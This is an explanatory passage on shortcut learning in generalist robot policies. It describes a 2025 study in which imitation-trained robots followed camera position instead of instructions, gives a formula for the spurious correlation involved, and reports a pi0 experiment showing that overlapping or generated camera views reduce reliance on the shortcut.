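Robots can also learn shortcuts, even when they train without reward. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that learn by copying recorded demonstrations, and so get no feedback on what other actions would have done. Many of these networks train on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings that different laboratories made separately. In a simulation, the researchers told three of them to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection. They had apparently learned to recognise the scene and ignore the instruction.

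To explain this, Xing and colleagues analysed a collection made of two equal parts with nothing in common. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the object's position, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera position. Within each part, u and v are independent. The link between them in the whole collection, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of u and v within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one object position and one camera position, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the camera position fully determines the object's position. If each part has four equally common values each of u and v, C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

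Even then, the camera position still shows which part of the collection a recording comes from. The link is weaker only because knowing the part no longer determines where the object is. Overlap between the parts removes the information about which part a recording comes from. If every object position appears equally often with every camera position, the camera position gives no information about where the object is.

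The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a network pretrained on a large set of robot recordings. They trained it further on two objects, each filmed from a different camera position, and then swapped the camera positions. In one variant, they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both positions. In another, they used an image generator to show each existing demonstration from the other position. People rated how much the robot followed the camera position instead of the instruction, with 0 meaning not at all.

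| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera position each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other position | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object also added demonstrations, which could explain part of the improvement. But the generated views helped too, without adding any new demonstrations.

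More variety can also make an agent rely more on a shortcut. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. The robot could then identify the task from the camera position alone, and its success rate on new combinations of task and position fell to zero. It needed to see the same task from different positions, just as the CoinRun agents needed to see the coin in different places.

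This remedy works well when the agent always has access to the right cue, such as the coin or the instruction, because it can learn to follow that cue once the misleading one stops working. Variety alone may not teach an agent to infer hidden rules, since V-MPO trained on constantly changing chemistries and still didn't learn to infer them from reward alone.
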